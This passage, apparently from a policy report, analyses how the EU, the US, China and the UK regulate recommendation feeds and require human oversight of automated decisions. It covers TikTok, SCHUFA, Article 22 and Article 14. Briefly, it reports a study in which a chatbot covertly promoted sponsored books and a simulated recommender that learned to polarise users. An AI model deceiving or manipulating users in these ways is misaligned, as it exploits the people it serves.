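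TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". In Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the company says they misrepresent its platform's architecture and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Outsiders could test the claim about control with pairs of automated accounts. Both accounts would watch the same diet videos to the end, but only one would press "Not interested" each time. If their feeds stayed nearly the same, that would show the button has little effect. Clubic notes that users can also reset the whole feed, an option the findings don't discuss, although TikTok then starts learning from their viewing again.

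### What has happened since the findings

All these findings are preliminary, and the Commission states that they don't prejudge the outcome. The company may now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. It can then confirm the infringement and impose a fine, accept binding promises from the company, or drop the matter.

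By late November 2026, the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking the Act but had not fined it, according to Infobae. One of these cases, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments. The case on Instagram's and Facebook's addictive design was also still open in early December, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. So neither company has yet had to change its ranking because of these accusations.

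Another case against Meta ended without a fine. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content, and on 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises binding. Users will need two clicks to reach the reporting tool, instead of 11 to 20. According to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta must also remove "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before they report anything. The Commission closed two other parts of the proceedings because the conditions for continuing weren't met.

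The Meta case took 13 months from preliminary findings to commitments, and Meta has four more months to carry them out. X's fine came about 17 months after the first findings against it. Cecilia Isola, a researcher at the Fondazione SERICS in Italy, told Stokel-Walker that the TikTok case would also take time. She said the Commission was unlikely to accept minor changes, since it had already judged TikTok's screen-time limits insufficient. On a similar timetable, a decision on TikTok's "For You" feed would come in late 2027 or 2028.

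The Act has changed some designs more quickly. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people with points for watching and liking videos. The withdrawal changed what users encountered but not how the feed ranked videos, and it doesn't show whether anyone watched less. *Agentic AI* calls it an open question whether the EU's rules will produce changes beyond initial compliance, and whether the audits they require can examine the underlying systems.

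### Why the AI Act's ban on manipulation rarely applies

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited an AI system if all of the following hold:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
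- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

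An ordinary feed usually doesn't meet the first condition, because users know that software is choosing videos for them and can see autoplay happening. The Commission's guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. The third condition is hard to meet too, because a feed typically affects what people do in many small ways, and no single video may have changed an identifiable decision.

Deliberate deception does not always meet the harm threshold. When Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to promote sponsored books without users noticing, it evidently changed some people's choices, but the harm was that they got a slightly less suitable e-book. The same technique might well meet the threshold if the product were a dangerous loan.

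The bans would most plausibly cover a feed that repeatedly showed weight-loss videos to a child with an eating disorder. According to the Act's introductory text, harm can accumulate over time, and the second ban could apply because of the child's age. A prosecutor would still have to show that the feed exploited the child's vulnerability and didn't just respond to viewing time as it does for everyone. The Commission has an easier task under the Digital Services Act because it only needs to show that TikTok assessed or reduced a risk inadequately.

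The word "purposefully" could also make the ban hard to apply. The ban covers distortion even when it is only an effect of a technique and not its aim, but the technique itself must apparently still be purposeful. It is debatable whether a strategy that software finds by trial and error qualifies. For example, the simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained learned to polarise its users although nobody had told it to.

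In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a broader rule that would have classed the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk AI, making them subject to the AI Act's requirements for risk management and human oversight. The final law left this out. No study seems to have tested whether the ban in the final law has changed what any feed shows, and any effect would be hard to detect because most feeds were never close to the ban's threshold.

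### American laws on feeds for minors

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for people under 18. The term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user. A platform needs a parent's consent to show one to a minor, but it may still show search results and posts from accounts the minor follows. California's law at first applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor. From 2027, companies must also take reasonable steps to find out.

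Under the EU's Article 38, a 15-year-old gets the profiled feed unless she turns it off, and hardly anyone does. The American laws reverse this default, so she gets the feed only if a parent turns it on. If people mostly keep the default, the American laws should affect far more of them than an opt-out would.

The reversed default could also work earlier. People in the X experiment began following new accounts that the algorithm showed them, which a teenager wouldn't do if her first feed showed only accounts she had chosen. But that experiment measured adults' political views on one platform, and a child can avoid the restriction by giving a false age or using a parent's account. There is still no good evidence of how such a law affects children's viewing, sleep or mood.

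The main legal objection is free speech. The companies argue that arranging posts is an editorial decision, like choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, and that the US Constitution protects it. They add that minors have a right to receive lawful speech, and that age checks burden adults too. California replies that it is regulating how a product works, whatever the posts are about.

The US Supreme Court accepted part of the companies' argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about laws in Florida and Texas. The Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this is also true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and gives them whatever they seem to want. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused a request from NetChoice, an industry group, to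 block California's law. The court reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade association couldn't settle the question for all its members. Google, Meta and TikTok have since sued California themselves.

The companies like to describe a feed to users and regulators as a reflection of what each person enjoys, but the more purely it reflects behaviour, the weaker their claim to be expressing a view of their own. In X's published code, the predictions come from users' behaviour, but the company chose the weights, the reduction for posts from strangers and the rules about harmful content. A court could reasonably protect the rule that demotes violent posts and still allow a state to restrict the use of a child's viewing time to make predictions.

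States have also sued companies instead of making rules about feeds. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case in which most US states accused it of deliberately designing addictive features for children and concealing its research on the harm, according to TechCentral.ie. A payment that large gives a company a strong reason to redesign its apps, but it doesn't show whether a new design reduces compulsive use.

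### China's rules on algorithmic recommendation

China's rules, in force since March 2022, combine many of these approaches. Companies must tell users the basic principles of their recommendation algorithms and offer either an option that doesn't use their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels the software has attached to them. A person could remove "weight loss" from her profile and keep the rest of her personalised feed. This might be more attractive than the all-or-nothing choice in the EU's Article 38.

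The rules also forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and recommending content to minors that could harm their health or encourage internet addiction. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. In late 2024 the authorities began a campaign to enforce these rules. One of its targets was "information cocoons", a Chinese term close to "filter bubbles".

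Other provisions serve the state more than the user. Companies must promote "mainstream" values and what the Chinese government calls "positive energy", and officials can require changes that an American court would probably reject. A Chinese feed can therefore be under tight oversight and still strongly steer people towards content that neither they nor the company chose.

The effectiveness of the protections for users is hard to measure. There seem to be no published, independent figures on how many people in China turn off personalised recommendations or edit their labels, and researchers can't easily run an experiment like the one Gauthier and colleagues ran on X. If viewing habits did change after 2022, the cause could be the new controls, the registration of algorithms, the content rules or companies anticipating what officials wanted. Comparing users who have the label controls with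 similar users who don't would separate the effect of the controls from the other possible causes, but every large platform in the country has had to offer them since the same day.

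## Rules that require a human decision-maker

Lawmakers have often required a human to take part when software helps decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a job. The best-known such rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

### What "solely automated" means

Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

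Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and an employee clicks "confirm". If the click counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the bank needs no exception and the applicant has no right under that article to have a person review the decision. A bank would then be able to avoid the article's duties by paying someone to click, while a bank that admits its process is automatic would have to meet them.

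Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't escape the GDPR's ban on certain fully automated decisions by having employees rubber-stamp the software's results, according to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has supplied.

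Nominal human review shouldn't take a system outside Article 22. In practice it can, because the organisation is the first to judge whether its own review is real, and the person affected usually sees only the result. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had decided to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff's part was much more than symbolic.

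Wilson and colleagues warn that people may learn very little about a decision once a human has had some part in it. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, so they go slightly too far in writing that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. But if a human was involved, people may be unable to demand an account of how the software used those data. Wilson and colleagues also note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies another reason to claim human involvement.

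### When a score is itself the decision

A company can also argue that its software only produces a score and that someone else makes the decision. The leading case on this argument is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

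The CJEU found that three conditions were met. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect on the woman was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if the affected person hasn't objected.

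The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closes that gap, but oddly, the person who must be available to intervene works for the scoring company and can correct the score but can't grant the loan.

The ruling also makes the legal status of a score depend on how much it influences someone else's decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was less clear whether the score counted as a decision than whether the other conditions were met, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of lenders' practice on this point. That description shows how often banks refuse people with low scores, but this doesn't quite measure how much the scores change banks' decisions. Suppose a bank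 refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If loan officers who couldn't see the scores would have refused 90 of those 95, the score changed five decisions. If they would have refused only 40, it changed 55. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the bank clearly draws strongly on the score only in the second case.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies when a bank calculates its own scores. The bank then has all the information, so the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise. But the score may steer the loan officer just as strongly.

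### The right to an explanation

An Austrian case settled what the scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it provided suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the company had already told her enough.

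An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The CJEU chose a simpler standard in February 2025. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for another year.

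A company can't withhold information from a person simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

Explanations of this kind work well for exposing mistakes about one person. They could also have revealed Robodebt's averaging rule to people who had earned nothing for part of the year. They are much less useful for finding a statistical bias. An applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score can't tell from that whether people in her postcode repay less often.

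The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council approved its negotiating text on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that Parliament had yet to adopt a position. The summary of the Council's text in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22. The existing article applies until any amendment becomes law.

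### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act takes a different approach and regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring, exam grading, public benefits and the courts. It applies whether the software decides alone or advises a person, so adding a reviewer doesn't take a tool outside it. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as appropriate and in proportion to the risk. They are shown here for a tool that ranks job applicants:

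| Clause of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand | Know the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the tool is unreliable for people with career breaks, and notice if their rankings suddenly fall |
| (b) Stay alert | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Read some applications before looking at their ranks |
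| (c) Interpret | Read the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 means "better than 80% of applicants", not "80% likely to succeed" |
| (d) Disregard | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Interview someone the tool ranked 200th |
| (e) Stop | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Suspend the tool for every vacancy after finding a fault |

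The employer, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements match fairly well the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a weakness: it concerns what overseers are able to do, not whether they do it. A recruiter who can override a ranking of applicants but never reads an application might meet most of its requirements, and it sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. The clause on automation bias covers only awareness of the problem. Designs that make people think before accepting advice are a stronger measure than a warning, and in experiments they reduced reliance on bad advice.

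*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* shows how easily a formal duty can produce poor oversight. In its workshop study, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, and were told that university rules required a human to do this. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Neither checking every answer nor checking selectively breaks Article 14, but a provider who had watched people try the task would know to design for selective checking.

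Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider this disproportionate. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But two people looking at the same misleading photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the real figure is probably higher.

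The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, so nobody yet knows how well they work. They will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The UK and California

The UK kept Article 22 in its version of the GDPR when it left the EU. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that the article let organisations make significant decisions without human involvement only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract made it necessary. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

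The law now generally allows an organisation to automate a significant decision, reversing the earlier default. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The law also now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve the system's output without real review is not enough. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

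The British rules give people less protection against automation itself than the EU rules do, but they may reduce the incentive to fake a human review. A British bank that admits its loan decisions are automated has to explain them and handle complaints, whereas a bank in the EU also has to qualify for an exception that permits them. There is no good evidence yet on whether British organisations have become more candid about automated decisions.

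California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets all three requirements, a business that uses the software for significant decisions about work, housing, credit, education or health care has to notify people, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. The business can sometimes offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out.

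In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill restricting automated management, but in September 2026 the state banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban's effect will depend on what a manager must do for a decision not to count as made by AI alone. A rule that any employee could satisfy with a click would have done little for the drivers Uber deactivated.

An earlier California law, in force since 2025, is more specific about what the reviewer must do. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A doctor who signed a batch of these denials without opening the files would break that rule, whatever the software had recommended.

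| Rule | Human involvement that changes what applies | What applies without it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer with authority who weighs the relevant data | A ban with three exceptions | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | "Meaningful" involvement | Permission with safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
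| California privacy regulations | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses other information and can change the decision | Notice, explanation and usually an opt-out | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| California's rule on firing | A decision not made by AI alone | A ban | Adopted in September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None: it applies in either case | The same oversight duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

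### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful oversight. In his view, they all rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence mostly suggests that people can't, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart.

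His second objection is that the policies provide false assurance. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can promise that an official will check every result. That promise makes the tool look acceptable, so nobody has to settle whether it is accurate enough or suitable for the task. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". The policies also let the agency and the software company blame the caseworker who approved a bad decision, though she neither chose the tool nor set her own workload.

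Green instead wants to put the burden on the institution, in two stages. Before adopting a tool, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool.

Such an experiment could compare people working alone, the tool working alone, and people using the tool. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, officials alone get 120 wrong, the tool alone gets 80 wrong, and officials using the tool get 90 wrong. The agency has a reason to adopt the tool, because its officials make a quarter fewer errors with it. But it can't describe the officials as a safeguard against the tool's errors, since their involvement raises the total from 80 to 90.

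Green's claim about human ability is too strong if it applies everywhere. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and some judges have outperformed the algorithm they overrode. This does little to weaken his proposal, which would let an agency rely on people wherever they pass the test. His claim about false assurance, that a promise of human review helps bad tools win approval, is plausible but harder to assess, because there seems to be no study comparing what agencies adopt with and without such a promise. Robodebt raised debts without any official judging them, so a government can also adopt a bad system without promising human review.

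Robodebt also shows a limit of his alternative. A rule requiring the department to publicly justify averaging might well have stopped the scheme, but officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal might have left it out of a public review too. Institutional review needs someone outside the agency who can demand the legal advice and the test data. Such a review is also slow and expensive, and a small council may be unable to run a proper experiment. Delaying a tool also does harm when the existing human process is worse.

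### What a person with authority still provides

A human reviewer may be worth having even if they don't reduce the average number of errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems have many roles besides correcting mistakes, such as justifying a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and bearing responsibility.

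Appeals are the strongest example. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong, including one from a woman wrongly listed as dead in a database. A clerk who glanced at all 10,000 files would probably miss her, and might change some correct decisions to wrong ones. But if the woman can reach an official with the power to correct the record, the official has only one case to judge and has evidence the software lacked. Such rare errors are often obvious to anyone who talks to the person concerned. The case for having a human hear appeals is therefore at least as strong as the case for having one approve every decision beforehand.

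Responsibility is a weaker argument for requiring a human decision-maker unless that person has real power over the decision. A named official can be questioned in court and may take more care as a result. But if she has 15 seconds per case and a manager who discourages overrides, holding her responsible mainly protects the manager, as Green argues. It would be better to hold the person who set the workload responsible.

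Green objects to treating human review as proof that a tool is safe, but he can still accept a right of appeal, and his critics can accept that reviewers need testing. They disagree about what to do when a tool is useful but its reviewers fail the test. Green's rule would keep the tool out of use until the agency could justify another arrangement. Someone who cares most about appeals might allow the tool with a well-staffed appeals office, although appeals help only people who know they have been wronged and are able to complain.

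### What a regulator could ask for

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A regulator could therefore put the burden on the organisation to prove that its reviewers really make the decisions.

Staffing records are the easiest evidence to get of whether people really reviewed the decisions. If the figures ProPublica reported for Cigna are right, its doctors spent a total of about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 78 doctors working full time for those two months. A company would struggle to explain a gap that large, even if it had an excellent oversight policy. If the records show that staff had enough time, the regulator has learned only that real review was possible.

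The regulator can check logs to see whether reviewers opened the original documents or only the page with the score. It should also ask what performance targets reviewers have and what extra steps, if any, they must take to depart from the tool's advice. Interviews with former staff could reveal whether people who overrode the tool got into trouble.

None of this shows that reviewers judge well. To test that, the regulator could require results from blind comparisons and planted-error tests, with someone outside the organisation choosing the cases and setting the correct answers. It would also need an independent check of a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. A bank that claimed its loan officers didn't draw strongly on a credit score could support that claim with the blind comparison, which would give the SCHUFA test a numerical measure of reliance that it now lacks.

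The regulator should then pick some errors that reviewers found and check whether the organisation fixed the underlying fault or only corrected the individual cases. It should repeat these checks whenever the tool or the workload changes, because a reviewer who had ten minutes per case during the test may, a year later, have only two.
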